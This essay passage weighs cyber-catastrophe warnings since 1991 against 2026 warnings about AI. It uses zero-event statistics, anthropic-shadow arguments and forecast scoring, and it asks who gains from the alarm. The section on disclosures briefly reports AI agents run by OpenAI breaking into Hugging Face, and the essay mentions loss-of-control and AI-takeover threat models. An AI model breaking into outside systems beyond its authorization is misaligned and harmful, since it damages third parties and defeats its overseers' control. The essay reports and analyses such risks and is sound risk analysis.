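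This doesn't mean all the repairs were useless. Countries with fewer computers had less to fix, and those that started late could use corrected software that customers elsewhere had already paid for. Some of the remaining faults also did harm. For example, a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. The comparison is mainly evidence against the claim that only enormous spending prevented a collapse.

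The attacker's motive seems to predict serious cyberattacks better than the quality of the target's defenses does, though the comparison behind this is crude. If good defenses were the main reason no catastrophe has happened, badly defended places should have had one. English hospitals in 2017 and Polish wind farms in 2025 were both badly defended, and neither country suffered a national disaster. The most persistent attacks on infrastructure hit Ukraine, the country that Russia most wanted to weaken.

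Unlike the date bug, which arrived in every country on the same day, a cyberattacker can avoid a well-defended target and choose another. Defenses may therefore have deterred attackers whom nobody ever heard about.

Defenders have stopped some attacks, including one on Ukraine's grid in April 2022. In January 2024 the American government announced that it had removed malware from hundreds of routers that Volt Typhoon was using to hide its activity. But even the blackout that Ukraine avoided would have been much smaller than a national one.

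If defense were the main obstacle to a large attack, the record should include many failed attempts at one. Governments may keep some of these secret, but an official who had stopped a cyber Pearl Harbor would have good reasons to tell Congress eventually. Companies also buy security software mostly because criminals attack them every week, so warnings of catastrophe may have contributed little even where defenses worked.

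### Ukraine and Iran at war

States are likely to show the least restraint in wartime. Russia was willing to bomb Ukrainian power stations, so concern for civilians can hardly have stopped it from hacking them.

Russia did carry out serious cyberattacks on Ukraine. Hackers disabled the Viasat satellite service as the invasion began. In December 2023 they wiped thousands of servers at Kyivstar, a mobile operator with about 24 million customers, after at least seven months inside its network. People lost phone and internet service for days, and some air-raid warnings stopped working. The next month, a cyberattack cut off heating to about 600 apartment buildings in Lviv for nearly two days in freezing weather.

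These attacks could easily have contributed to deaths, but they did far less damage than the missiles, and Ukrainians restored the services. The war therefore supports Gartzke and those who stress technical limits. The cyberattacks were still limited even with most of the restraint gone. Russia also had an army ready to exploit the disruption, as Gartzke thought an attacker would need, but it gained little from the disruption.

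Ukraine is an imperfect test for two reasons. Its defenders had years of practice and a lot of help from Western companies. Russia also had missiles, which destroy a transformer more reliably than malware does, so it had less reason to solve the hard technical problems of hacking than a country that can't easily bomb its enemy.

Iran is in roughly that position with the United States. In 1996 the research organization RAND published an exercise that imagined Iran launching devastating cyberattacks on its neighbors and the United States during a crisis in the Middle East. Thirty years later, Iran and the United States are at war. In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) recalls the exercise and judges that cyberattacks have so far been the least effective of Iran's responses. He has criticized predictions of cyber doom for years, including in his study with Middleton, so he isn't neutral.

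Attackers have certainly been trying. In late July 2026 a coordinated attack hit more than 30 water and wastewater systems in Minnesota, as part of a campaign in at least seven states, according to *The Iran War Hits Home* (2026). Panetta had included water supplies in his list in 2012. CBS News' *A brief timeline of Iranian cyberattacks on U.S. companies* reported that investigators looked into whether Iranian hackers were responsible, but by mid-August they hadn't formally blamed anyone. Musheno (2026), in *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems*, treats the attacks as Iranian and says they took months to prepare, which would fit the slow preparation seen in Ukraine. Writing more than two months later, Lawson called this kind of response the least effective, which he could hardly have done if the attacks had poisoned a city.

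The American government has been fairly careful about blaming Iran. The secretary of homeland security said that Iran had targeted American infrastructure since the start of the war, but he didn't link Iran to a recent series of large outages, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Homeland Security chief*. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Peace deal unlikely to stem Iran's hackers, US officials say* that American officials expected the hacking to continue despite the preliminary peace deal the two sides reached in June.

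The war was still going on in November. By then The Wall Street Journal was describing a new level of aggression from Iran, which experts had long considered a second-tier cyber threat (quoted in Political Wire's *Iran’s New Cyber Playbook Is to Create Real-World Havoc*, 2026). This suggests that restraint is not the whole explanation, since fear of American retaliation is a weak deterrent for a government already at war with the United States. Some mixture of Iran's limited skill and the difficulty of a large attack has more likely protected Americans so far.

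Neither war tests the most dangerous case, in which a country with first-rate hackers fights the United States. Russia has very skilled hackers but is not at war with the United States, while Iran is at war with it but has weaker hackers. China has the skill and has had access to American infrastructure, but the two countries are at peace. No such war has happened yet, though Volt Typhoon seems to have been preparing for one.

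### The brakes on a catastrophe

Governments have not launched a large attack in peacetime probably mainly because they would gain little from one and might suffer a great deal for it. In wartime, the difficulty of causing physical damage and the speed of repairs seem to matter more. Defenses help in both cases, but the record contains too few large failed attempts for them to be the main explanation.

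A single change can weaken more than one of these brakes, so it would be wrong to multiply their chances of failing as if they were independent. A war can make a large attack both more useful and less likely to be deterred by fear of retaliation, and a tool that replaced expert knowledge would also shorten the preparation.

| Brake | What it depends on | Where it held | Where it was weak |
|---|---|---|---|
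| A large attack gains little | A human attacker with interests, who weighs them sensibly | Russian operations did not turn Ukraine away from the EU | Japan attacked in 1941 anyway |
| Fear of retaliation | A human attacker whom the victim can identify and hurt | China has not publicly used its access to American infrastructure | Russia attacked Polish heating plants in peacetime |
| Criminals want payment | A human attacker who needs victims able to pay | The Colonial Pipeline gang said it wanted no wider disruption | Gangs keep attacking hospitals |
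| Physical damage takes rare knowledge | Scarce skill | The Kyiv attackers got network addresses backwards | Many Polish sites shared equipment and default passwords |
| Careful attacks take a long time | Slow preparation that defenders can notice or interrupt | BadRabbit took a year and did little | NotPetya took six months because its makers gave up control |
| Victims recover quickly | Recoverable damage, backups and people free to help | Ukrainian crews closed breakers by hand | Nobody has tested recovery from many destroyed transformers |
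| Defenders stop attacks | Defenders who recognize an attack in time | Security software blocked a wiper in Poland | NotPetya infected 20,000 Merck computers in five minutes |

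## What decades without a catastrophe can prove

Thirty-five years without a cyber Pearl Harbor are evidence against predictions that one would come soon. The more often someone expected such attacks, the stronger that evidence is, and a short calculation can quantify it. The same calculation shows why the lack of an AI catastrophe so far proves very little.

### The rule of three

Suppose a cyber Pearl Harbor is equally likely every year, regardless of what happened in other years. If such attacks come at an average rate of r a year, the chance of seeing none in t years is e^(−rt), where e is about 2.718. At an average of one attack every ten years, r is 0.1, and the chance of seeing none in the 35 years from 1991 to 2026 is e^(−3.5), or about 3 percent.

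Statisticians often rule out a rate if it would leave less than a 5 percent chance of what actually happened, which here is 35 years without an attack. Solving e^(−35r) = 0.05 gives a rate r very close to 3/35, or 8.6 percent a year. The record therefore makes it hard to believe that attacks occur more often than about once every 12 years.

If none of n patients has suffered a complication, the true risk could still be as high as about 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand gave doctors this shortcut in a 1983 medical journal article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) repeated the advice for surgeons who reported no patient deaths. *What to Do When Nothing Has Happened?* (Freeman, 2011) describes engineering safety reviews in which someone wrongly says that an accident has a frequency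 of zero because it has never happened.

The 8.6 percent is a worst case, not the most likely rate. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, propose 2/(5n) as a best estimate when nothing has gone wrong. With n at 35 years, that gives 1.1 percent a year, or one attack in about 87 years. The record is also consistent with a rate of nearly zero, so any single estimate depends partly on prior beliefs.

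*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows how much those earlier beliefs can matter. In its example, 167 patients receive a new contrast agent, which makes organs easier to see in a scan, and none has a serious reaction. By the rule of three, the risk could still be as high as 1.8 percent. But the old agent harmed only 0.15 percent of patients, and there is little reason to expect a new one to be twelve times worse. Taking the old agent's record into account lowers the estimated risk for the next patient to 0.022 percent. People who disagree about whether hackers can cause mass destruction at all will likewise draw different conclusions from the same 35 years.

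### A warner and a skeptic

The record is more useful for comparing two predictions. Suppose that in 1991 a warner expected a cyber Pearl Harbor an average of once every 10 years, and a skeptic expected one every 100 years. The chance of no such attack since then was 3 percent by the warner's estimate and 70 percent by the skeptic's, so the record favors the skeptic by about 23 to 1. Someone who thought in 1991 that the two were equally likely to be right should now be about 96 percent sure that the skeptic was, if those are the only two choices.

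The record counts much less against a more moderate warning. If the prediction was one attack in 30 years, there was a 31 percent chance of seeing none, and the record favors the skeptic by only 2.3 to 1. The record also can't show whether the skeptic was too worried, because it favors someone who expected one attack in 1,000 years over the skeptic by only 1.4 to 1.

The record is strong evidence against an attack being likely within a few years, as Panetta seemed to expect, but very weak evidence against a rate of one or two a century. Even one attack a century would be a serious danger, with about a 26 percent chance of at least one in any 30 years.

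These figures also depend on the starting year. Much less infrastructure was online in 1991, and one could argue that the real test began in 2010, when researchers discovered Stuxnet and it became clear that software could wreck guarded machinery. Counting from 2010 leaves 16 years and reduces the evidence for the skeptic from 23:1 to about 4:1.

| Record without a catastrophe | Years | Highest plausible rate | How strongly it favors "once in 100 years" over "once in 10" |
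|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks since 1991 | 35 | 0.086 a year | 23 to 1 |
| Cyberattacks since 2010 | 16 | 0.19 a year | 4 to 1 |
| AI agents | 2 | 1.5 a year | 1.2 to 1 |

The last row covers only about two years because AI agents able to act widely by themselves have existed for only that long. Two years without a catastrophe rule out only rates above 1.5 catastrophes a year, which hardly anyone has predicted. AI agents have not yet caused a catastrophe, but this is almost no evidence about whether they will in the next ten years.

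### If the danger has changed

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall applied the same formula to a much longer record in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019). *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years, so they conclude that the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is probably below 1 in 87,000. They also show that if the rate varies over time, the bound applies only to its average.

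A long-run average can hide a large recent increase. Suppose cyber Pearl Harbors occurred at a rate of one a century until the end of 2024, and the rate then jumped to one a year. The chance of seeing none by now would be about 10 percent, so the usual 5 percent test would not rule this out. The record also puts no upper limit on the rate during a war between the United States and a country with first-rate hackers.

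Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore offer no reassurance about nuclear weapons or other dangers that early humans did not face. But we can still use the old record to work out how much more dangerous a threat must have become for a claim about it to be true. In their example, anyone who claims that a natural disease has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of wiping out humanity in any given year has to explain how modern conditions made disease at least 14 times as dangerous as it used to be.

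The same reasoning applies to a forecast that gives a catastrophic attack a one-in-three chance within a year, like one in the next section. That chance implies a rate of about 0.4 attacks a year, nearly five times the highest rate consistent with the cyber record. If that rate had applied since 1991, the chance of no attack by now would be less than one in a million. The forecaster therefore has to claim that conditions have changed, for example because AI now supplies skills that attackers used to lack. That may be true, but the forecast's credibility depends on the evidence for such a change.

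A fivefold increase is also the least that the forecaster has to explain. Measured against the best estimate of 1.1 percent a year instead of the upper bound, the forecast implies a rate about 35 times higher. Winkler and colleagues use the case of Casey, the newborn daughter of one of them, to show how choosing a cautious bound can backfire. She was the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder in a program that had correctly cleared about 13,000 others. Using the rule of three's upper bound for the false-alarm rate gave her a 1.8 percent chance of having the disorder, while using their best estimate of that rate gave her a 5.3 percent chance. The upper bound on the rate of cyber catastrophe similarly understates the increase that the forecaster has to attribute to AI.

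None of this gives a bound for loss of control, which does not depend on anyone choosing to attack.

### Heavy tails

A quiet record is also better evidence about a typical year than about the average harm. Suppose an attack that kills 100,000 people has a 1 percent chance of happening each year. The average toll is 1,000 deaths a year, but a 35-year record has a 70 percent chance of showing no deaths.

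Financial losses from cyber incidents behave somewhat like this. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (Shevchenko, Jang and colleagues, 2022) studied 4,667 incidents from 2008 to 2020 with publicly known losses. The median loss was $108,000, but the mean was $16.8 million, about 160 times as much. The largest 0.5 percent of the losses, about 23 incidents, added up to roughly as much as all the others. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme cases are rare but still too likely to ignore.

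It is hard to estimate how often losses larger than any in the data would occur. In this dataset, 5 percent of losses exceeded $10 million, 1.4 percent exceeded $100 million and 0.17 percent exceeded $1 billion. Losses above $1 billion were therefore about eight times rarer than losses above $100 million. If each further tenfold increase in size made losses eight times rarer again, a similar database would record a loss above $100 billion about once in 110 years. The average loss would then be infinite, because losses would grow in size faster than they became rarer.

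But losses above $10 million were less than four times as common as losses above $100 million, so the drop in frequency gets steeper as losses grow. If it keeps getting steeper at the same pace, the wait for a $100 billion loss is more than a thousand years. Both guesses fit the same 13 years of data, but they would lead to very different plans.

Treating the incidents as independent makes the problem worse, since one attack can cause many of the largest losses. The Cyentia Institute's *IRIS 20/20 Xtreme* (2020) examined 103 of the largest cyber incidents from 2015 to 2019, most of them recorded separately for each company affected. NotPetya accounted for nearly 20 percent of the losses and for nine of the twelve incidents in the quarter when it struck. An estimate of the danger based on data available a month before NotPetya would not have included the most expensive attack of the period.

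This is a reason not to treat the worst attack so far as a limit, but it isn't evidence that a cyber Pearl Harbor is coming, because an attack can cost a great deal without killing anyone. Only six of the 4,667 losses involved industrial control systems or other connected physical equipment, far too few to show how likely extreme losses are from the kind of attack Panetta described.

### What near misses add

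Near misses can supply some of the information that a count of catastrophes leaves out. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even, but a count of nuclear wars would show zero for that year, just as it would for a calm one. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that if one nuclear war in a thousand would end humanity, Kennedy's lower figure implies about a 1 in 3,000 chance of extinction in 1962. That is more than four times their most cautious upper limit on the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes.

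Analysts can estimate the rate of catastrophe from near misses by multiplying how often near misses happen by the chance that each would have become a catastrophe. For example, if there have been three cyber near misses since 1991 and each had a 10 percent chance of becoming a national disaster, the implied rate is 0.9 percent a year. With a 50 percent chance, it is 4.3 percent. Both rates are consistent with the absence of a catastrophe so far, so most of the disagreement is about how close each case came to disaster.

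The public cyber cases mostly support the lower figure, or something below it. If the 2016 attack on protective relays near Kyiv had worked, it might have wrecked equipment at one substation, which is far short of a national disaster. But a count of three would leave out any near misses that were mistaken for ordinary faults, as the attack on the smaller Polish heating plant almost was. A later section considers whether recent incidents with AI agents count as near misses.

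### Survivors cannot see extinction in their past

A country hit by a cyber Pearl Harbor would still have people to record it. Because nobody would survive human extinction, anyone who checks the historical record will find that extinction has not happened, however dangerous the past was. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) warned that people who infer safety from the Earth's long survival may have "a false sense of security". In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued that estimates based on past frequencies systematically understate the probability of catastrophes that destroy their observers.

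In a simple model from *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), P is the chance that a catastrophe strikes in some period and Q is the chance that humans survive it. Among histories in which humans survive, the share that includes a catastrophe is PQ/(1 − P + PQ). If P is 50 percent and Q is 10 percent, that share is only 9 percent. Survivors who judged the danger by how often catastrophes occurred in their own past would greatly underestimate it.

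Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the historical record does not give biased estimates of risk just because only survivors can examine it. The main reason is that survival is itself evidence of lower risk. Imagine 1,000 inhabited planets, half with a 50 percent chance of extinction per century and half with a 10 percent chance. After a century, 250 of the dangerous planets and 450 of the safer ones still have people. All the survivors see a past without extinction, but they are right to become somewhat less worried, because 64 percent of the surviving planets are the safer kind, up from 50 percent at the start.

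Survivors see fewer catastrophes in their past than the true rate would predict, but they are also more likely to live where catastrophes are rare. Thomas argues that the two effects cancel out, so the observed rate is still a fair guide to the true one. Toby Crisford's *Against Anthropic Shadow* also denies that survival biases the estimate, though he called himself extremely uncertain. The argument that the effects cancel out seems persuasive for someone who starts out unsure how dangerous the world is, as nearly everyone does.

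Researchers can also test for the bias. If extinction usually came within 1,000 years, the few species that survived long enough to study their own past would typically have reached that point in about 1,000 years. Humans have survived for at least 200,000 years. In Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' simplest model, correcting for the bias changed their limits by less than a factor of two. The correction is large only if intelligent observers almost never appear early, which they consider implausible. Tegmark and Bostrom used a similar idea for disasters that destroy whole planets. If these were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. They concluded that outside causes destroy a planet less than once in a billion years.

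The dispute hardly matters for AI yet, because two years of survival are very weak evidence even if Thomas is completely right. Many losses of control would also leave witnesses, so their absence from the record counts as evidence in the usual way.

### Do failed warnings discredit the next one?

The cyber record is also part of a broader argument that because experts have predicted many technological disasters that never came, the AI disaster will not come either. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) argues that the "sheer number" of such expectations suggests a common pattern behind them. The essay also accepts that people should judge each prediction's own reasoning separately.

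A careful version of this argument would use a base rate for experts' alarms, found by listing every case in which qualified people publicly predicted a catastrophe by a certain date and counting how many came true. If 2 out of 50 did, a new alarm would start with a 4 percent chance of being right, and its supporters would need specific evidence to raise that figure. This is a sensible way to treat a warning that one can't judge on technical grounds, and it doesn't require showing that the experts are foolish or dishonest.

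Even a record made up entirely of false alarms would prove less than people tend to assume. If 20 comparable alarms had all been false, the share of such alarms that come true could still be as high as 14 percent. With 100 false alarms, the limit would be 3 percent, which is still a high chance of a catastrophe. These limits also assume that the alarms are independent. Officials repeated the cyber Pearl Harbor warning for decades, but each repetition relied on much the same reasoning, so it might be fair to count them all as one alarm.

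Nobody seems to have compiled such a list, and people who make the argument usually offer a few examples. Scott Alexander attacked this habit in a 2024 essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, after seeing someone compare fears of AI to old fears of coffee. One false alarm shows only that false alarms exist, which everyone already knew. Alexander looked for a better principle behind the comparison and didn't find one. It isn't enough that the world has never ended, because many of the usual examples, such as overpopulation, were predictions of mass death, and plagues and wars have caused mass death.

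He also lists dangers that people took too lightly, including tobacco and leaded gasoline. He argues that anyone using false alarms as a rule of thumb would have to show that they are more common than neglected dangers. That standard is slightly too demanding, because a harm that nobody warned about is not evidence of how reliable warnings are. Tobacco and lead are good counterexamples only because some doctors raised the alarm before governments acted.

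Alexander's point about selection is stronger. An example found by someone looking for false alarms is almost no evidence, while a randomly chosen one would be a little. Alexander admits that his own side also selects its examples, as when it recalls that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one.

It is also hard to decide which warnings failed. In *the doomers were right*, algon33 replies to the coffee comparison that many of the ridiculed prophets had a point. Rulers feared that coffeehouses would breed revolution, and Alexander notes that people did organize revolutions in them. But a warning can be right about a harm and wrong about its scale. Weavers who feared machines were right to expect lost jobs, but their warning should count as a successful prediction of catastrophe only if they had predicted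 one.

The choice of comparison class can greatly change the estimate. In *AI Reference Classes*, Zachary Freitas Groff (2023) used several classes to estimate the chance that advanced AI causes human extinction by 2070, and got results from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no suitable class exists and that governments should not rely on such numbers.

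Groff's range supports their complaint about precision, but it isn't a reason to ignore the risk. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of everyone dying is high, and Groff treats the exercise as a reason for concern. But most of the classes did not support odds of extinction above one in two, so people who think extinction is likely need arguments that go beyond precedent.

Warnings are better grouped for comparison by what would cause the catastrophe than by their rhetoric. The cyber warnings therefore belong with warnings of AI misuse but not with warnings of loss of control, which resemble them only in coming from alarmed experts and predicting catastrophe.

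## How AI catastrophe warnings compare as forecasts

Several of the AI warnings of 2026 include a deadline, and one includes a probability. Most of the cyber warnings made over thirty-five years included neither. But many of the people giving the AI warnings have something to sell or want to influence a law, and the events they predict are often as vague as those Panetta predicted.

Five faults weakened the cyber warnings as forecasts. Speakers often left the event undefined or set no deadline. Some stood to gain from alarm. Many relied on an analogy, usually Pearl Harbor, and some presented an invented scenario as evidence that the attack was coming. A warning with all five faults can still be true, but listeners need some other reason to believe it.

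### Five warnings

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement is a claim about priorities. Extinction is a clear event, but nobody can score the statement as a forecast because it gives no date or probability and doesn't separate misuse from loss of control. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 1 percent could sign it as readily as someone who put it at 50 percent, since even 1 percent would justify a lot of effort.

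In June 2026 the heads of six cybersecurity agencies issued a joint warning on behalf of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The most quoted line of NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) is "The timeline is not years, it is months." The sentence before it is about AI models that will transform both hacking and defense, so the timeline is for new capabilities. The agencies also wrote that "breaches will occur", which was very likely to be true, but they did not predict an attack of any particular size.

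Journalists made the warning stronger. CyberScoop reported that models "capable of wreaking havoc" were months from being publicly available. In *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years*, Regan (2026) described models whose attacks could overwhelm governments and companies. In 2023, a headline similarly changed "moderately likely" in the World Economic Forum's survey to "imminent".

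If CyberScoop understood them correctly, the agencies were right within weeks. Analysts at the hedge fund Bridgewater date the first truly "cyber-capable" models that anyone can download to the same summer. The agencies' forecast about the tool was good, but it didn't cover what people will do with it.

OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* (August 2026), signed by more than 100 companies, predicted that AI-enabled attacks would become "far more widespread and sophisticated" in the coming months. This forecast of a trend is much closer to Clapper's warning of a run of smaller attacks than to Panetta's warning of a paralyzed nation. It could also easily be judged correct, because the letter never specified how large an increase would count as "far more". Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) turned the trend into a deadline, reporting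 that organizations "now only have months to prepare".

The letter's signers included technology companies, banks, insurers and security vendors, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026). They mainly proposed giving defenders AI that is good at security, which several of them sell. But banks mostly buy security and have little reason to exaggerate a threat that worries their customers. The signers also asked AI companies to provide "significant funding" for defenders who can't afford protection, though TechInformed found no deadlines or binding commitments in the letter.

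Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported on 9 October that many AI industry insiders expected a major event within six to 12 months, or by October 2027 at the latest. Officials at the companies thought it would most likely be a cyberattack that cut off access to banking, the internet, or even power and water. The forecast has a usable deadline, but the insiders are anonymous and "many" could mean five or fifty. Nobody specified how many people would have to lose service, or for how long.

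That omission matters because some outages are nearly certain. For *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) interviewed more than 50 leaders in government, AI, business and cybersecurity, who unanimously expected constant and highly disruptive attacks over the next 18 months. In the best case they described, people would sometimes lose access to their banks or to air travel for a day. A day without banking, which might count as the catastrophe in the other Axios article, is therefore part of the best case in this one. VandeHei and Allen also thought that most of the recent malfunctions came from organizations trying to secure their own systems. If a rushed patch shuts down a large bank next spring, someone will probably cite the outage as proof that the insiders were right, even though it wasn't caused by an attack.

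Bridgewater made the best forecast of the five. Attar and Habib (2026) wrote in *Current Efforts Aren’t Enough to Slow the AI Cyber Virus* on 13 November that the firm was managing money on the basis of a one-in-three chance of "an economically destabilizing attack within the next year". The forecast's Brier score will be 0.11 if no such attack happens and 0.44 if one does. A 1 percent forecast would score almost zero and 0.98, respectively.

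Bridgewater's forecast still describes the event too vaguely. The attack presumably has to be worse than NotPetya, which didn't destabilize any large economy. But it doesn't have to kill anyone, so the forecast could come true without a cyber Pearl Harbor.

Attar and Habib based their concern on a count of public incidents, corrected for reporting delays. Exploits of flaws with no patch had roughly doubled since capable downloadable models appeared, and the average time between a flaw's disclosure and its first use by attackers had fallen from a month to 11 days. These are good reasons to expect more attacks, but if the mix of large and small attacks stays the same, doubling the number of attacks only doubles the chance of a very large one. A one-in-three chance implies a 35-fold increase over the best estimate from the cyber record. A lower bar for "destabilizing" could explain some of the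 difference, and the rest would have to come from attacks becoming more frequent and more severe. Attar and Habib left the likely impacts for a later article.

The figure may also be higher than the analysts believe. An investor who would be ruined by an attack might reasonably prepare for a one-in-ten chance as if it were one in three. But Bridgewater, unlike Panetta, can lose money by being wrong. It could also gain if it bets on a crisis and other investors then come to share its fears.

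| Warning | Event | Deadline and probability | Speaker's interest | Borrowed analogy | Scenario as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety, 2023 | Human extinction | Neither | Company heads signed, but so did academics | Pandemics and nuclear war | No, and it offers no other evidence |
| Five Eyes agencies, June 2026 | New hacking and defensive capabilities | "Months", no probability | Alarm can bring agencies money and authority | None | No |
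| Open letter, August 2026 | More widespread and sophisticated attacks | "The coming months", no probability | Many signers sell AI or security | None | No |
| Insiders quoted by Curi, October 2026 | A "major event", probably a cyberattack | October 2027, no probability | Companies want to shape the laws that follow | The "day after" a nuclear war | Partly: the companies rehearse it |
| Bridgewater's Attar and Habib, November 2026 | An "economically destabilizing" attack | November 2027, one in three | The fund invests on its forecast | An epidemic | No, it counts incidents |

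AI catastrophe warnings improve on the cyber warnings most clearly in their deadlines. They are weakest in how they define the event. Only the 2023 statement names an event that nobody could later dispute had happened, and it has no deadline.

### The "day after" exercises

Curi's article mainly described how executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other firms were preparing for an AI catastrophe by privately working through what the public and politicians would do afterward. Five days later, Lawson published the most direct comparison yet between these exercises and the cyber warnings.

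He argues that the companies are repeating a script from thirty years of cybersecurity debate. In this script, a catastrophe is inevitable, the public will panic, and Washington will act only afterwards unless fear of the scenario persuades it to act sooner. Journalists help by treating the scenario itself as evidence of a threat, reasoning that if such serious people are worried, everyone else should be too.

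Lawson traces the script to the Cold War. RAND helped develop modern wargaming in the 1950s. In 1983 about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about the aftermath of a nuclear war, and President Reagan wrote in his diary that it had affected his views. In the early 1990s RAND borrowed the film's title for a planning method, which it used in exercises about cyberattacks, including the 1996 exercise about Iran. Later productions included the simulation Cyber ShockWave and the television film *American Blackout*. Lawson describes some of these productions as little more than marketing for companies that sold cybersecurity.

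He calls such exercises "official fiction" when governments produce them to guide policy, and "nonofficial" fiction when companies use them to influence policy from outside government. In his view, an AI company that rehearses a disaster is telling a story aimed at Congress. He adds that appeals to fear often backfire and leave nobody better off. He doesn't oppose planning, and he accepts that some political scientists have made wargaming more rigorous.

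Curi's reporting supports much of this. The companies' planning focused mainly on "racing to educate members of Congress". Executives knew regulation had no chance of passing at the time, but they wanted to influence the laws politicians would turn to after a disaster.

RAND is also still running the exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a "Robot Insurgency" scenario from the series Day After Artificial General Intelligence. Participants played senior national security officials and recommended a response. Such an exercise can show whether officials would know whom to call, but it can't show how likely a robot insurgency is, because the organizers wrote the insurgency into the scenario.

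An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company's disaster scenarios are "not treated as inevitable" and help it prepare for a range of circumstances. Anthropic declined to comment. OpenAI's reply is a reasonable account of the exercises, since a hospital that holds fire drills isn't predicting a fire. Curi also reported that many top AI researchers and executives privately believe a major incident is inevitable, which is compatible with what the spokesperson said about the exercises. Only these private beliefs amount to a forecast, and nobody has been named as holding them.

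Lawson is right that an exercise doesn't make the event more likely. The benefit to the company is less clear than in the cyber case. A contractor that sold network security would have profited from a scare about hackers, whereas AI executives are preparing for a public revolt against themselves. Some of the proposals they face would pause advanced AI development or ban superintelligence. They still have an interest in helping to write the rules before angrier people do. That interest would explain why they talk to Congress, but it doesn't show that they invented the danger.

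### Who gains from the alarm

AI warnings are arguably better founded than the cyber warnings were, and some include numbers. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) recounts several from September 2026. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years at more than 10 percent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that AI could take over the entire internet in six to 12 months. Hubinger's warning is a real forecast, although nobody could score it if extinction occurred. Amodei's, like Panetta's, uses the word "could", so a year without such a takeover would not refute it.

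Franzen was more worried about people using AI to oppress and kill one another than about AI killing everyone, so he accepted a version of the misuse claim but doubted the most extreme version of loss of control.

Some of those giving warnings also have no AI to sell. Bengio is a university professor, and Hinton left Google in 2023, shortly before he signed the extinction statement. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". The cyber debate had independent experts too, but officials and contractors did the most to spread the idea of a cyber Pearl Harbor.

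Developers have also disclosed embarrassing incidents. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI released a technical report the next month and admitted that it could have reacted sooner, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The research groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent assessment, which found that about 700 agents had taken part, TechInformed reported. The Pentagon, by contrast, kept secret the proof it gained from Eligible Receiver.

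However, openness about one incident doesn't show that a catastrophe is coming, and OpenAI may have had little choice about publishing. Investigators at Hugging Face, the victim, had recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions. OpenAI's report also came out one day before the open letter calling for wider use of defensive AI. The timing could be a coincidence, but OpenAI sells such AI and had good reason to want people thinking about the break-in that week.

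Serazio (2026), who teaches communication at Boston College, has studied more than seventy television advertisements for AI. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, he accepts that the risks may be real but thinks that warnings of extinction also advertise how powerful the product is. He writes that an AI that can end civilization "can surely handle some work emails". OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering stock offerings that might value them at a trillion dollars, and investors at that price want a very powerful technology. Serazio also notes that AI leaders had signed a letter with a similar warning in March 2023, before hundreds of billions of dollars in further investment.

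Serazio's argument fits warnings about what people could do with AI much better than warnings about losing control of it. When a company announces that its model can find flaws in any software, the warning can work as advertising because customers will pay for that ability. It is much harder to see how a company would attract customers by announcing that its agents broke into another firm and that it responded slowly. Serazio's argument is also hard to refute, since he could accuse a company that kept quiet of hiding the danger. And it can't explain the warnings from Hinton or Bengio, though academics may gain attention and research money from alarm.

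People with no AI to sell can exaggerate its dangers too. Lawson (2026), in *The Rhetoric of AI Panic*, criticizes a post by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long attacked AI companies' claims. Marcus wrote that an October attack on refrigeration systems in France "may have been facilitated by agents". The page he linked to did not mention AI agents, and experts told Politico that the hackers had most likely used traditional methods. Lawson calls this appropriation, which means using the fear caused by one event to raise concern about another. He also objects that Marcus combined hacking, deepfakes and AI's effects on education into one large threat.

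Lawson also criticizes people who say what "will" happen, a habit he calls determinism, but this complaint is less convincing. Such statements may well be overconfident, but saying that something "will" happen by a given date is more useful for scoring forecasts than saying that it "could". Most of these statements don't give a date.

Skeptics have their own interests and often do no better on the same tests. In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) call the alarm about AI a "technopanic", meaning an intense public, political and academic response to a technology. Such a response can still be correct, so the label doesn't show whether the alarm is justified. Two of the three writers work for policy groups that generally oppose heavy regulation of new technology.

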